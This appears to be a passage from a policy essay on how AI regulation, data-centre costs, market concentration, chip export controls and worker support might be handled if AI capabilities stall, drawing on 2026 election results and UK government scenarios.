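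Who bears the rest depends on how each state organises its electricity supply. In most of Texas, competing companies own the power plants and lose money if demand disappears, although all customers share the cost of the main transmission lines. In Georgia, one regulated utility builds plants and recovers approved costs from its customers. The state's utility commission approved about 10 gigawatts of new supply in December 2025, mostly for data centres. Jacobson reports in *Ballot box uprising reveals 'thorny issue' likely to aggravate GOP for years* that Democrats have since gained control of the commission, which also oversees the utility's contracts with large users. That change may have more effect on who pays than any ban on building.

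In August 2026 Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new data centre connections to the grid during an audit, though he had earlier courted the industry. Data centres already used 8% of the state's power, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the campaign group Public Citizen found Texas was still issuing some permits, and that the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.

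Voters elsewhere took a similar view, passing nearly all of 47 local measures to restrict data centres, with 77% of the votes, by Slade and colleagues' count. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 favoured tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to a monitoring group cited in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Two days after the election, OpenAI promised that residents would not pay for its data centres' electricity, according to the Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes how it handles data centres amid outcry* (2026).

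A moratorium limits how much anyone can lose on new sites, but not on plants already under construction. The industry's trade group replies that communities will forgo tax revenue, though some states give much of that revenue away. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost $3.3 billion. Investors are better placed to bear the risk, since they can judge a data centre's prospects and collect the profits if it succeeds. Requiring deposits before construction would put the risk on investors more directly than a ban would, though it would also favour the richest builders.

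### Concentration among the survivors

Even without a bust, the Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to dominate frontier AI until 2030, while cheaper, less capable models become widely available. A bust could drive out independent developers and leave only companies with profits from other businesses.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Six equal companies score about 1,670. If two fail and the other four split their customers equally, the score rises to 2,500. If one survivor takes over both, it reaches 3,330, so who buys the failed companies affects concentration about as much as the failures do.

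A surviving company might argue that buying a failing one does no harm because the failing company would have closed anyway. US authorities accept this argument only if the failing company cannot recover and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less. Large companies can also avoid a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology.

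Some safety researchers might welcome having fewer developers, because regulators could watch them more closely and the developers might race each other less. But a handful of companies would find it easier to resist regulators, particularly if governments had come to depend on them. Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee of the UK House of Commons, wants Britain to put planning for a crash on the agenda when it presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Agreeing then on how to review emergency takeovers would be easier than during a panic, when the richest bidder is often the only one ready to act.

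### Whether to legislate during a stall

One view is that a stall removes the reason for most AI regulation. Rules written for superhuman systems would burden companies that sell office tools, and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. The opposing view is that a stall is the best time to legislate because officials can study systems that no longer change every few months.

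In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technologies. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it. A stall in AI capabilities would give officials more time to learn about the harms, but dependence would still grow as people continued to build AI into their work.

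A rough calculation helps to compare keeping rules during a stall with repealing them. Suppose a set of rules costs companies $200 million a year and matters only if progress resumes. Keeping it through a five-year stall costs $1 billion. If there is a 20% chance that progress resumes before legislators can pass repealed rules again, keeping them is worthwhile if their absence would then cause more than $5 billion of damage. A serious attack on hospitals or power grids could cost more than that. But the calculation assumes that the rules would prevent the damage, which they would not do if they targeted the wrong danger.

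Some AI rules depend on forecasts more than others. Rules against harm that current systems cause, such as computer break-ins by AI agents, need no forecast to justify them. For systems that may never exist, legislators could set duties that begin only when a model passes a stated test, such as completing month-long research projects without help. Such a law would impose little burden during a stall, though developers could be tempted to avoid the test. A law that expires after five years is riskier, because legislators would have to renew it when public interest was lowest. A mandatory review would keep the law in force unless they voted to repeal it.

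### Rivalry and export controls

If the best models stop improving, an early lead in research loses value and countries gain more by using AI well. In "Slow Burn", one of the UK's two slow-progress scenarios, China becomes more competitive through large-scale deployment and industrial capacity (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). In the other, "Open Frontier", China is the leading supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe.

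The usual argument for US export controls is that fewer chips mean weaker Chinese models. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese customers may buy, and in November Bessent expected no change, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*. He said China had ordered few of them while building up its own chip industry, which he considered many years behind. The administration was also trying to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Bessent had blamed the Commerce Department for acting slowly against suspected intermediaries.

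In a stall, controls on chips would no longer protect a growing lead in capability, but they could still limit how many copies of a model China could run, which matters for factories, cyberattacks and military planning. That limit would weaken quickly if models kept needing less computing power to run. Suppose controls left China with a fifth of the chips it wanted. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell fivefold a year, the controls would delay China by about a year in reaching each level of use, and by less if it fell faster. If the computing power needed stopped falling as well, the controls would limit China's use for as long as its own chips remained inferior.

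Supporters of chip export controls can answer that a stall might end suddenly, and the country with more chips could then be the first to exploit the method that ended it. Critics can reply that controls encourage China to build a chip industry it would not otherwise need. Both effects are plausible, and the value of the first depends on how likely AI progress is to restart.

The case for restricting American data centres abroad is much weaker if AI capabilities stall. On 20 November Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and threatened heavy penalties, in a clip played during CBS News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). If advantage comes from deployment, keeping US companies out of foreign markets would help bring about the Chinese dominance that "Open Frontier" describes.

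### Three policies in three futures

The UK government's advice to officials includes testing a plan against each scenario to find where it fails, according to Global Government Forum. The table applies that test to incident reporting, independent audits and worker support. It splits worker support into income support and retraining because the two perform differently.

| Policy | Stall, with or without a bust | Steady progress | Rapid progress |
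|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Useful, as more agents cause familiar failures | Useful, as new failures appear | Useful if reports arrive within days |
| Independent audits | Useful, but funding may collapse | Useful if repeated for each major model | Useful only with continuous access |
| Income support | Helps laid-off workers, misses new graduates | Helps, at growing cost | Helps, but needs new sources of tax |
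| Retraining | Works if other jobs are available | Works for some occupations | Likely to fail |

Incident reporting works best across these scenarios because it is cheap and does not depend on any forecast. In a stall, reporting laws should cover companies that run agents as well as those that train models, since small or second-hand models could cause many of the incidents. In rapid progress, California's 15-day reporting deadline would be too slow for most incidents, although the state requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies may also hide mistakes that could drive customers away. US aviation reduces this problem by usually waiving penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days.

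Audits are useful in all three futures, but no single design suits them all. A three-month audit is reasonable if capabilities stall but too slow if they advance rapidly, in which case auditors would need to work inside the company all the time. After a bust, auditors who rely on donations from AI fortunes could lose their funding. A fixed fee on large developers, collected by a public body, would be a steadier source, though the body would need a reserve for years when developers fail.

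Income support works in every future if people do not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. The United States used to give extra help to workers displaced by trade, but they had to show that imports had caused their job loss, and the programme stopped accepting new workers in 2022. Proving that AI was the cause would be harder, and in a bust, builders and engineers would lose work because AI had disappointed. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem but requires recent earnings, so it misses graduates who never get a first job. They could be among the main losers even in "Slow Burn", where AI mostly displaces junior staff. Retraining depends on knowing which jobs will last, so a government that can afford only one form of worker support should choose income support.
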